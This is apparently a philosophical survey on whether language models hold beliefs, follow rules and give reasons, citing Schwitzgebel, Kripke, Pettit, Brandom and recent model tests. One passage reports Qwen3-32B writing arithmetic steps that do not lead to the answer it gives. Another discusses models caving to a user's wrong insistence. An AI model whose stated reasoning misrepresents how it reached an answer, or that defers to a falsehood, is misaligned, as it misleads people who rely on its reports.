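Developers have since released much stronger models, so the manganese result is not evidence about current ones. In a retest, a correct answer would not be enough. A model that errs 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of being right twenty times in a row. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need about 300 correct answers in a row. She would also have to ask questions that depend on the fact, such as how many more protons a cobalt atom has than a manganese atom. To test stability, she could suggest without evidence that the answer is nickel and see whether the model changes its answer.

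Models that write a chain of thought complicate the retest. Such a model might list the row of elements every time and always finish with cobalt. This might show only that it can reliably reach the answer, just as a person who can work out that 17 × 23 is 391 need not have believed it beforehand. The five conditions do not clearly distinguish believing an answer beforehand from being able to work it out. The tester could partly separate the two by comparing the model's answers with and without the intermediate text.

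Schwitzgebel's other main example is an imagined nursing robot that normally goes straight to the drawer where the pills are kept. While it is away, someone moves the pills. At pill time the robot goes to the old drawer, and it tells anyone who asks that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them, and then searches or calls for help. A machine that replayed a fixed route would also go to the old drawer, but it would then hold out an empty hand to the patient. The nursing robot uses the information about the drawer in its speech, movements and plans, and stops relying on it when the evidence changes. It therefore meets the conditions for belief*, extended from text to action.

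Schwitzgebel predicts that people will soon stop pronouncing the asterisk, and that asking whether such robots "really" believe will come to sound like a philosopher's quibble. He is predicting a change in the meaning of "believe", not claiming that nonconscious robots have beliefs in the present sense. His schmelief argument may support that stronger claim, though. If Trina and Jordan need a shared word, a conscious nurse and a nonconscious robot that both expect to find pills in the drawer may need one too. He replies that we also care about the inner lives of those whose beliefs we discuss. That is plainly true of friends but less obviously true of a robot sent to fetch pills, and he says he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural version of his view.

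### Beliefs that exist but are not a natural kind

The Polish philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of Studia Semiotyczne on his book of the same name, calls this position belief irrealism. He uses "real" for natural kinds, categories whose members have much in common besides what defines them, so the two claims are consistent. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko contrasts valves with predators. Valves come in many designs and have little of interest in common beyond what makes them valves, whereas predators seem to share many further features. He thinks beliefs are more like valves, or like heads of state, which exist even though a ceremonial president and a near-dictator have little in common apart from their title.

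He borrows an example from Crispin Wright to show why. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because she enjoys cold water. If we know only that she has the belief, we can predict little except that she will say the sea is cold when the subject comes up.

Posłajko's claim is compatible with the auditor's success in predicting 95 of the pharmacy assistant's 100 replies. The auditor attributed a desire as well as a belief, and only to a single system. Posłajko's claim is about everyone who believes that there is no approval, which might include the pharmacist and even the customer, and they could behave quite differently from the assistant. One system's behavior can show a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, even if those who share a belief do not form a natural kind.

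Posłajko and Schwitzgebel disagree about what ordinary people mean by "belief". Posłajko thinks people attribute beliefs on superficial evidence but then infer a stored inner state that causes the behaviour. He regards this inference as a mistake and wants to revise the concept. His main evidence that people make this inference is that they say someone acted "because" she believed something. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" can also refer to a disposition, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. Posłajko finds it simpler to read "because" causally in psychology, as we do in most other explanations, but admits he has no quick argument for this. The use of "because" is, by itself, weak evidence for either view.

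Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, objects that the grounds for saying socially constructed beliefs exist are also grounds for calling them real. As Posłajko understands him, Curry thinks that we can make many successful predictions by attributing beliefs correctly. Posłajko replies that we can correctly apply a category, such as head of state, without learning much from it. He is right about the logic, but how much we can predict from an attribution of belief is an empirical question, and Posłajko treats the reality of beliefs as an open question.

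For an irrealist, "the model believes that P" can be true even if nothing stored in the network is that belief. Posłajko nevertheless requires more for belief* than Schwitzgebel does. He describes a robot that is roughly a mix of a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to pursue aims that others have set. He doubts that this robot is a true believer, because it has no motivations or plans of its own. The pharmacy assistant would probably fail for the same reason. The requirement seems too strong, since a person who only carried out other people's plans would still have beliefs about how to do so.

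Posłajko adds that we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims. If belief has no hidden essence, he argues, we have some freedom to decide how widely to apply the concept. A regulator might then refuse to say that the pharmacy assistant believes anything, to keep attention on the company's responsibility. That could be a sensible policy, but it would not help an engineer predict when the assistant will release a drug.

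### Belief as make-believe

Mental fictionalists treat talk about beliefs as a useful fiction. Studia Semiotyczne lists Adam Toon, author of *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), among them. On this view, neither "the model believes that P" nor "the pharmacist believes that P" is literally true, so the view doesn't single out machines. Posłajko objects that fictionalism may refute itself, because people seem to need different attitudes towards statements of fact and statements within a fiction to tell them apart, and fictionalists deny that such attitudes are real.

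Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a fictionalism about what chatbots appear to say, which avoids this problem because it applies only to machines. Many theories of meaning imply that chatbot output is meaningless because it does not come from a speaker with the right intentions. Yet people learn things from it. Mallory proposes that the output is literally meaningless but has meaning in a game of make-believe. He takes from Kendall Walton the idea of a prop, an object whose actual properties help to determine what the players should imagine. Some of these games teach us about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and find out where Crotone is. In the same way, a user who imagines that Siri has answered her question can find out when a film starts.

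Mallory supports this by reinterpreting a famous story about ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program for months, but when she tried it, she soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if she had really believed the program was a person, we would expect her to have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

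Mallory's account extends easily from saying to believing. "The assistant believes there is no approval" would be true of a character in the game and false of the software, but the pharmacist would still learn something from it about what the software is likely to do. Mallory applied his theory only to the chatbots of the time and allowed that later systems might really use language.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that users are not pretending when they say that ChatGPT tells them things. If someone says that her refrigerator is angry and a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, she takes it back. If she says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend asks whether it really tells her things, she says yes and describes the directions. People can also change the rules of a game of make-believe, as children do when they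 decide that a broken stick is still a whole sword, but users do not feel free to decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a question about films.

These are good reasons to doubt that most users are playing a game, but they show less about belief. A driver would probably insist that her satnav told her to turn left, without accepting that it believes anything. Someone sure that ChatGPT told her the way might also hesitate if asked whether it really believed the directions.

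### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, on a par with human beings, which can believe things, want things and make plans. They start from the observation that it understands questions, answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes. They add that mental features come in a network, so anyone who accepts that it answers questions should accept the rest. Whatever reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Choosing answers that serve those goals takes reasoning. On their view, the pharmacist's remark that the assistant thinks the customer is mistaken is an ordinary truth about the assistant.

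A common response is that the system is just a next-word predictor. Cappelen and Dever reply that "it is an X" does not imply "it is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but not just a basketball player, and a van Gogh is more than pigment in oil. A sceptic might add that next-word prediction explains everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, she has explained the understanding, not shown that it is absent. If it excludes understanding, she has assumed what she set out to prove. This answers the objection, much as Millière and Buckner's point about redescription does, but does not support the claim that ChatGPT understands anything.

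For that support, Cappelen and Dever rely on people's ability to recognise minds. They put our success rate well above 99 per cent, because we hardly ever take a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. But we built up this record when only humans could hold a long conversation. If we recognise minds partly by fluent conversation, the record is little evidence that we can judge machines that converse fluently. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry and point out that people readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that we do not look only for human bodies, but it cannot show that our judgements are reliable, because the author of a story decides whether its creatures have minds.

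Someone might also accept that the assistant answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that exams make sense only if correct answers are evidence of knowledge, and that it is special pleading to treat machines differently without a reason. The manganese case gives one reason for caution, because we can usually expect a student who answers correctly to give the same answer tomorrow, but we couldn't count on this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since their premise requires reliable answers to a variety of questions, and they can still hold that the model knew the capital of France.

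Cappelen and Dever's conclusion makes them inflationists in Grzankowski and colleagues' sense, but it does not give them a deflationary account of belief. They say explicitly that they are not functionalists. They treat conversation as strong evidence of mental states but do not claim that having those states consists in conversing. Similarly, finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence that he is the murderer, but standing there is not what makes him one. Thought experiments about mindless systems that behave just like us therefore show only that the evidence could mislead, which they already accept.

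A follower of Ryle could accept their argument, and so could Fodor, who would take the conversation as evidence of inner representations. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of their discussion, whereas for Schwitzgebel the same observations could establish belief* but not full belief. Whether behaviour is evidence of belief or constitutes it would matter if engineers found that the pharmacy assistant took everything it wrote from an enormous table of stored replies. Given a good argument that no believer could work this way, Cappelen and Dever could conclude that the evidence was misleading. A purely behavioural superficialist would still attribute the same beliefs to the assistant, provided its dispositions had not changed.

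## Following a rule as taking part in a practice

A system's dispositions may be enough for it to believe something, but following a rule requires more, because a rule can be broken. If the pharmacy assistant one day agrees to double a dose, its dispositions have produced that answer just as they produced its earlier refusals. To say that it has broken the pharmacy's policy, we need a standard that its behaviour can fail to meet.

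### Conforming, running and following

A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity and cannot get it wrong. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, call such behaviour rule-governed. They contrast it with rule-following, in which mistakes are possible, as when a diner calculating a tip gets the percentage wrong.

Software that runs an encoded rule is harder to classify. Suppose the pharmacy's stock system contains a line of code that rejects any change of dose without a prescriber's number. Unlike the rock, the system contains a written rule, which causes the rejection. But if a programmer had mistyped the line, the system would have run the mistyped version in the same way.

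If the programmer's rule were whatever the code does, a bug would be part of the rule, and a failing chip would change the rule rather than break it. Seo and Thorson point out that real code contains errors and real computers malfunction, so nobody treats the machine's output as always correct. If the programmer says instead that the rule is what the code is meant to do, she still has to explain what makes the code mean that.

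Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, explains following a rule as a kind of control. An air-conditioning system controls the temperature of a room by keeping it within limits when hot or cold air comes in. Someone who follows a rule similarly keeps her judgements in line with it, but she does so consciously and intentionally, and knows that she may fail. She need not think about the rule every time. Pettit says she can rely on habit, much as a cowboy lets a herd find its own way and steps in only when an animal strays. Habit might lead her to mistake a pepper for a tomato, but she will think again when she bites into it.

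Pettit also describes a simple robot that pecks at triangular doors. On the functionalist account of belief he favours, the robot believes of a particular door that it is triangular. But it follows no rule, because it cannot think about triangularity itself and try to judge correctly whether things are triangular. Someone can therefore attribute beliefs even to simple machines and still deny that machines follow rules.

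### Wittgenstein's regress and Kripke's quus

The policy in the assistant's prompt allows only a prescriber to change a dose. Suppose a customer asks whether she may take her daily tablet as two halves, one in the morning and one in the evening. To settle this, the pharmacy could add a second rule that splitting a tablet does not change the dose, but someone would then have to decide whether that rule covers slow-release tablets. Every interpretation of a rule adds more words that someone has to apply.

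Wittgenstein argued that if following a rule always required an interpretation, any action could be made to fit the rule. An inner voice would not help, because one would also have to obey the voice correctly. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp in what we call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. For example, he said that a traveller can go by a signpost only where people have a custom of using signposts.

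Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a sceptical argument in 1982. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
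x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 when asked for 68 plus 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. She might reply that she was taught to count out two heaps and then count them together. The sceptic can then ask what she meant by "count".

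### Why dispositions do not settle the rule

Her disposition to answer 125 is not enough to make addition the rule she meant, because her dispositions are finite and addition also covers numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. A defender of dispositions can appeal to what she would say if she had a larger brain and more time. But some ways of enlarging her brain would lead her to answer as quus requires. To choose the ones that keep her adding, the defender must already know that addition was her rule. Barman and colleagues raise the same difficulty for a language model's learned probabilities, since nothing about its training cases guarantees that the pattern continues beyond them.

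Dispositions also include dispositions to make mistakes. *Constructing Commitment* (Kiesselbach, 2012) discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is asked to keep adding 2. He does well until he reaches 1000, and then writes 1004 and 1008. He may have made a mistake, or he may have correctly followed the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If his dispositions determine which rule he is following, the second description must be right, and anyone who regularly forgets to carry must also be correctly following a different rule.

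According to Pettit, Kripke's main objection was that a disposition is about what someone will do, whereas a rule is supposed to guide them towards what they should do. If being disposed to give an answer made it correct, they could not have answered incorrectly.

### A network whose weights can all be read

An engineer can read every weight in a neural network, though she cannot look inside a pupil's head to see how he adds. A hypothetical model gets 99 per cent of short sums right and 60 per cent of long ones. Without random sampling of tokens, its weights determine a single output, N(a, b), for every pair of numbers that fits in the prompt, so the model always computes N correctly. What, then, makes it a faulty adder rather than a perfect computer of N?

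Reading the weights gives the engineer complete knowledge of N, but the three objections still apply. N covers only numbers short enough to fit in the prompt. It includes wrong answers as well as right ones. And although the weights determine the output, they don't determine whether it should have been a + b.

The engineer might find that one part of the network carries digits properly and another part interferes with it. This discovery might help her repair the model. But she can call the second part an interference only if she assumes that the network is supposed to add. Someone who took N as the standard would say that both parts were working correctly together.

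Dennett's test for patterns is a better reply. If the answer to a long sum needs about 50 bits, listing the model's answers to 1,000 such sums takes 50,000 bits. Describing the model as an adder, and recording which 400 sums it gets wrong and its answers to them, takes only about 21,000. Because this description is so much shorter, addition is a real pattern in what the model does. Most quus-like functions would not compress the answers nearly as well.

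But suppose that all 400 mistakes happen because the model drops the carry from the thirteenth column. The shortest description is then "adds, but drops that carry", which has no exceptions. By this test the model would be following its own rule perfectly, although we would ordinarily say that it adds badly. This is because compression picks out the best description of what a system does, including its systematic mistakes.

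Some real networks look much as if they compute quus. Barman and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94 per cent of these sums right, but only 0.1 per cent when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none when they were three or four digits longer.

They also looked inside the network with a linear probe, a simple statistical model used to read information from a network's internal activity. For sums of numbers below 1,000, the probe recovered the last digit of the answer 12.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. For a second network, whose training was designed to improve how it represents numbers, the figure was 84.8 per cent. Yet this network still got only 0.1 per cent of the longest sums right. Better information about short sums had not given it a procedure that extended to long ones, although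 Barman and colleagues allow that it may also have had trouble representing the longer numbers.

### Agreement, teaching and correction

Kripke accepted that no fact about an individual, taken alone, could answer the sceptic. On the solution he found in Wittgenstein, we say that someone means addition when she gives the answers that most of us would give. Pettit describes this as an honorific, a way of approving of her as a member of the community. On this account, the invented model would be a faulty adder because its answers differ from ours.

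This explains why we can criticise an individual's sums, but a community's dispositions, like an individual's, are finite and include mistakes. If most people dropped the same carry when adding two very long numbers, their shared answer would still be wrong.

Pettit gives agreement a smaller role. He imagines creatures like us who do not yet follow rules, and asks how they might begin to. They respond to patterns, as his robot does, so after meeting a few tigers they react to new ones in the same way. They also act together, and to plan a hunt they have to think about a kind of animal rather than a particular animal in front of them. They invent the word "tigroo" for the kind. At this stage, each uses the word whenever she feels inclined to. If two disagree about an animal, they can walk away, and neither has reason to think she made a mistake.

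Pettit answers that teaching gives them a reason. A teacher and her pupil assume that "tigroo" picks out a single kind, and that both can generally recognise it. If they disagree, one of them must be wrong, and they look for an explanation, such as distance or poor eyesight. Asking other people is usually a good way to find out who is wrong. Each can now try to use the word correctly while knowing that she might fail, which is what Pettit means by following a rule.

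On this account the majority can be wrong, because people consult the majority to learn about the animal and not just to agree with one another. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that earlier generations missed the colour violet, which began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s.

Pettit calls his view realist, but it is still deflationary about rules because it explains rule-following by dispositions and shared activities, without any inner item that contains all the rule's future applications. It assumes that the creatures already have beliefs and intentions, so it needs a separate account of those. Pettit also admits that a solitary creature could conceivably notice that its responses varied, work out what was distorting them, and try to correct for it, though he thinks this is unlikely without teaching. If it can happen at all, a community is the normal route to rule-following but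 not strictly required.

### Is the practice account circular?

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher influenced by Sellars, holds that norms arise from people's practical attitudes of treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Critics object that he faces a dilemma. He might describe these attitudes in purely non-normative terms, as dispositions to reward some performances and punish others. But any finite record of rewards and punishments fits infinitely many norms, just as the pupil's numbers fitted more than one rule. Or he might say that a performance is correct if people *correctly* treat it as correct, which is circular. Gideon Rosen compared this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if it is correctly attributed to Vermeer.

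Kiesselbach defends Brandom by comparing norms with money. A dollar note is valuable because many people are disposed to exchange goods for it, and it makes sense for each of them to accept it because the others do. This circularity is part of the system of trade and does not undermine the explanation. Once the system is running, an individual can be wrong about value. Someone who insists that a new Rolls-Royce is worth only $1,000 is mistaken, even if he would sincerely refuse to pay more.

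Kiesselbach adds that a person who says what something is worth is taking part in the market, not describing it from outside. If she means what she says, she is ready to trade at that price, and her trades affect what the thing is worth. He thinks statements about correctness work the same way. When a teacher says that 1004 does not follow 1000, she expresses her own practice of counting and helps keep that practice going among others.

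The comparison is convincing for prices, which depend only on what people will exchange, but less convincing for sums, because 68 + 57 would still be 125 if everybody started answering 5. Kiesselbach can let us say that such a community had gone wrong by its own standards, since we can speak as imagined members of it. But he also lets another theorist say that the community has merely changed its rule, and he regards the dispute as mostly idle. By the end he has stopped asking what makes an answer correct and instead explains what people are doing when they call it correct.

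That may be all we need for the adder. The engineer who calls the model faulty takes part in ordinary arithmetic and expects the model's answers to meet that standard. She can agree that it computes N perfectly and still send it back for repair. Her expectation makes the model subject to a rule, but a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is subject to a rule in the same way, and it doesn't follow one. A model that does follow a rule must therefore take some further part in the practice.

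### Whether a language model takes part

In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) distinguishes conforming to norms from participating in them. A captioning system that writes "there is a tiger" under pictures of tigers conforms to a norm of English. If a speaker says the same thing, a friend might object that the animal is only an oversized tabby cat, or that it is a leopard, since leopards have spots and tigers have stripes. The speaker might then accept the correction, defend her claim or question the friend's authority. For Schlangen, participating in a norm means treating it as a possible reason for acting, one that people can offer, ask for and challenge.

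Schlangen argues that even a sufficiently accurate system would need this, because accuracy presupposes a single set of correct answers, and there isn't one for a word like "weed". In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes, and chose vegetables. No set of labelled examples could have settled the case, because the parties disagreed about which standard to apply.

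Schlangen wrote about systems such as GPT-3, which tended to carry on when a conversation went wrong. Current assistants ask for clarification, accept corrections and quote the policies they apply, so this part of his case has weakened. He also argued that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, and that the organisation deploying it must therefore take responsibility. Improvements in conversation do not remove that difficulty. Kiesselbach remarks that nobody needs to punish a trader who overpays, because she loses her money anyway. If the pharmacy assistant misstates a price, the pharmacy or the customer bears the loss.

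Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because only the people who receive its outputs enforce the standard of correctness. To follow the rule, the machine would need a position in a practice of mutual assessment, in which others could challenge and sanction it and it would bear the consequences. Fenoglio says that no evidence about behaviour could show that a system meets this requirement, however capable it becomes. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

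He is right that a position in a practice differs from an ability, as holding a driving licence differs from being able to drive. But he supports his claim with Kripke's conclusion that no fact about an *isolated* system settles what counts as correct, and a deployed model is not isolated. We can observe whether people challenge it, rely on its objections and change their own answers in response. We also usually give people positions because of what they can do, as when a driving test decides who gets a licence. Behaviour may not be enough for a position, but it is relevant to whether a system should have one.

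Seo and Thorson hold that whether an AI system follows rules depends on how it has developed through contact with its surroundings, so a snapshot of the system cannot show whether it does. In their view, GPT-3 had only learned to imitate a fixed body of text, whereas a rule-follower produces sentences that others question and correct. They allow that these others could be machines, which raises the separate question of whether machines can share rules among themselves.

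### Tests of whether models apply a rule

Barman and colleagues doubt both that models take part in a practice and that they have the abilities to do so. They argue that a speaker is accountable to a community that keeps correcting her, while a model in a test is judged only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of judgements about particular cases. They add that a practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what enables anyone to produce them. They think producing correct answers requires abstraction, which is forming a general function from particular cases, and recursion, which is applying a procedure repeatedly to its own output, and they propose testing for both.

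In the abstraction test, ten models read school problems such as one about Janet, who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then use its own formula on a matching problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. On 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B got 92 per cent of the second problems right and Qwen3-8B got 90 per cent when they solved them directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model got 87 per cent right and the smaller one 72 per cent.

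Qwen3-32B could write a correct formula and still misapply it. It wrote correct formulas for 191 of the problems. It solved 181 of the matching problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits.

For recursion, the prompt contained an explicit rule for adding column by column, and the model had to write out every step before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote steps that lead to 100000 and then gave the right answer, 96460.

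That example shows the gap between conforming to a rule and applying it, because the model gave the correct sum but did not get it from the steps it had written. How far a model's written steps reveal how it reached an answer is a separate question. The low scores on long sums are weaker evidence that the model is not following the rule, since a child who drops a carry in a 35-digit sum is still trying to add. Barman and colleagues expect a rule-follower's accuracy to decline gradually as sums get longer, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the model is not following the rule.

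They tested only models with publicly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and switched off Qwen's extended reasoning in the word-problem and recursion tests. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current systems. A collapse is also not inevitable for this type of network. When they gave another small model extra signals marking which digits belong in the same column, its accuracy rose from zero to 34 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer than any it was trained on.

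Testing how reliably a model adds cannot answer Kripke's sceptic, who can always devise another function that fits the results so far but gives a different answer to the next sum. These tests assume addition as the standard. Their results are useful when people already judge the system by that standard.

### Correction in training and in conversation

During training, people treat a model's outputs as correct or incorrect when they rank its replies. Norms begin in a similar way in Brandom's account, with creatures that shape one another's conduct by inflicting harm or giving pleasure. Later, the creatures also assess these reactions, so a punishment can itself be inappropriate. Training usually lacks this second layer of assessment. If a rater mistakenly marks 125 as the wrong answer to 68 + 57, the weights shift towards some other answer, and the model has no chance to object. To that extent,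 developers hold the model to a standard much as a technician holds a scale to the kilogram when she recalibrates it.

Correction by a user is closer to teaching, because the model can reply. Suppose it answers 115, and the user points out that it forgot to carry. The model adds the numbers again and agrees on 125. To test what this shows, the user can also insist on a wrong answer, such as 5. If the model gives in both times, it is deferring to the user, not keeping track of the sum. Pettit's creatures defer to others in order to get the animal right. Similarly, a model could recheck the sum, accept the good correction and reject the bad one. If it did this reliably across many subjects, it would have much of what Pettit requires for following a rule, though we would still need to decide whether it was trying to get the answer right.

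Such a correction may not last, because conversations typically leave a deployed model's weights unchanged. If a pharmacist explains to the assistant why it must not advise splitting slow-release tablets, it may still advise the next customer to split them. The assistant may still have been following the rule in the first conversation, since a person with severe memory loss can follow a rule for as long as she remembers it. But a pharmacist would not let an apprentice who needed the same correction every day advise customers alone, and she would have to write the exception into the assistant's prompt herself.

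## Giving reasons as making moves that others can challenge

A customer told not to split a slow-release tablet will probably ask why. If the pharmacy assistant replies that a broken tablet may release its whole dose at once, the customer can question this, check it, or use it to decide what to do with her other tablets. Brandom's theory of reason-giving starts from these further moves. It is called inferentialism because it holds that a sentence's meaning depends on what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out.

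### Commitment, entitlement and the score

Sellars's "space of reasons" contrasts with the order of causes, in which one event brings about another. Brandom illustrates the difference with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot responds reliably to colour, as a thermometer does to heat. But it does not take "That's red" as grounds for "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green". A child who can make these inferences has claimed that something is red when she says "That's red", even if the same colour prompted the same sounds from the parrot.

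In Brandom's account, asserting something commits the speaker to it, and others may hold her to that commitment. She is entitled to the commitment if she has adequate grounds for it. Someone who passes on a rumour is committed to it without being entitled to it. Someone who has read a train timetable is entitled to claim that the train leaves at a certain time, even if she never says so. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People sometimes assert both, but they cannot be entitled to both. Scorekeeping is tracking what everyone in a conversation, oneself included, is committed and entitled to.

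Speakers are also committed to consequences of their claims that they have not noticed. For example, anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is not entitled to deny that Paris is a city in France. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives this example and proposes a way to measure whether language models respect such consequences.

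What follows from a claim often depends on background information. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, recalls Brandom's example of a berry described as red. A red raspberry is probably ripe, but a red blackberry is not. A speaker who mistakes a red blackberry for a raspberry will conclude that it is ripe, while a better-informed listener will hold her to the opposite conclusion. So two people can keep different scores of the same speaker's commitments.

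This account of meaning doesn't refer to the speaker's inner states, which makes it attractive to people who study language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) explores it as an alternative to distributional semantics, which explains the meaning of words by the contexts they occur in. But Brandom also requires speakers to undertake commitments, and it is much less clear that a language model can do that.

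### One exchange, move by move

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant when to leave for the station. It writes that her train is at 9:10, so she should leave by 8:30. When she asks why so early, it adds that the walk takes 30 minutes and that she wanted ten minutes to spare.

The user has no reason to doubt the assistant, so she treats it as entitled to its claims by default, as people usually treat one another. She can also hold it to a claim it never wrote, namely that if she leaves at 8:45, she will reach the station at 9:15 and miss the train.

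She can also use the assistant's answer in other conversations. If her husband asks why she is leaving at 8:30, she can tell him what the assistant wrote, and if he doubts it, she can take his question back to the assistant. For Brandom, a speaker who asserts something licenses other people to use it as a premise and takes on the responsibility of justifying it.

The user now replies that the timetable has changed. The train may still leave at 9:10 under the new timetable. But if the assistant was relying on the old one, it has lost its grounds for the departure time, and it is no longer entitled to assert that time or to give the advice based on it. It is still committed to both, so it owes her an answer.

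| Claim on the assistant's score | After its advice | After "the timetable has changed" | After it withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at 9:10 | Committed, entitled | Committed, not entitled | Not committed |
| The walk takes 30 minutes | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled | Committed, entitled |
| The user should leave by 8:30 | Committed, entitled | Committed, not entitled | Not committed |
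| She will miss the train if she leaves at 8:45 | Committed, entitled | Committed, not entitled | Not committed |

The assistant does not have to withdraw its claim at once. The user has also made a claim, so the assistant can ask where she saw the change or look up the new timetable. If the train still leaves at 9:10, the assistant regains its entitlement to the claim. If the new timetable gives 8:55, which is incompatible with 9:10, the assistant has to give up its original claim.

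To withdraw its claim that the train leaves at 9:10, the assistant must do more than apologize. It must stop asserting the claim and drop whatever depended on it, so it should now tell the user to leave by 8:15. It should keep the 30-minute walk, which nobody has challenged. It must also not use the old time later, for instance when she asks when a friend should meet her on the platform. If it has set her alarm for an 8:30 departure, it should reset the alarm.

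Muhammad ran a test of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model recommended regulation over a ban, partly because such companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then told it that long-term studies show AI companions make users more withdrawn and worsen their mental health, and asked whether it should change its view. It replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. Muhammad objects that the model never itself asserted that its earlier claim was false. He concludes that it described what revising its view would involve but did not revise it.

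This seems too harsh. Muhammad made up the finding for the test, and a careful person who heard of unnamed studies might also answer with "if". At least until it could check, the travel assistant would be right to reply that *if* the train now leaves at 8:55, the user should leave by 8:15. Muhammad acknowledges that three prompts to one model make a narrow test. A better test would give the model evidence it could verify, then a task that depends on the disputed claim without mentioning the dispute.

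Models would have to withdraw fewer statements if they claimed less in the first place. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to explain what is wrong with overclaiming. When speakers claim more than they are entitled to, readers draw further conclusions that the speakers will never have to answer for. If the travel assistant has seen only last year's timetable, it is entitled to say that the train left at 9:10 last year, and the user would then know to check.

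### Leighton's irenic pragmatism

Whether the assistant's messages count as assertions depends on which theory of meaning is right, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton proposes irenic, or peace-making, pragmatism as a way to make progress without settling the disagreement. He models it on Arthur Fine's approach to the philosophy of science. Fine noticed that realists and anti-realists rely on successful scientific theories in the same way, and he advised against treating the metaphysics either side adds as compulsory.

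Leighton finds a similar common core in theories of meaning. They all recognise that language helps people coordinate, and that this takes responding appropriately to what someone has said (uptake), clearing up misunderstandings (repair) and changing answers that turn out to be wrong (correction). In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for and the model describes the Louvre. She explains that she meant Paris, Texas, and the model apologises and tells her about that town's replica Eiffel Tower.

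Theories of meaning add different requirements to this core: some require the speaker to have certain intentions, others a causal connection between words and things, and others a biological function. Leighton would add such a requirement only where it helps to explain something. To explain how the user caught her train, we need to know that the assistant corrected the time and that she relied on the correction, but not whether the assistant intended anything. We might need intentions to explain why she would resent a friend who deliberately gave her the wrong time.

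Leighton treats the link between words and the world in the same way. On his minimal account, "the train leaves at 9:10" is about a real train because people are entitled to treat it that way, within a practice where anyone can challenge the claim and an empty platform counts against it. Other theories require more for this entitlement, and he leaves that dispute open.

Leighton's conclusions so far favour the models, but he then distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model responds to norms when it adjusts its output to meet them. If a user tells it that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, it apologises and corrects itself, but it might repeat the mistake in a new conversation. To own a norm, a speaker must recognise that it binds her. She treats her statements as her own commitments, recognises her mistakes as hers, understands the reasons she gives as a defence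 of what she said, and bears the consequences. Leighton thinks current models do none of this and that the difference is one of kind, not degree.

Leighton considers whether a chain of thought or a long-term memory would close the gap. A model may reason that an action is right, then reason to the opposite conclusion in a new conversation, with no pressure to reconcile the two. A memory store lets the model retrieve what it wrote last week, but he argues that retrieving a statement is different from treating it as a commitment that one must keep, defend or take back.

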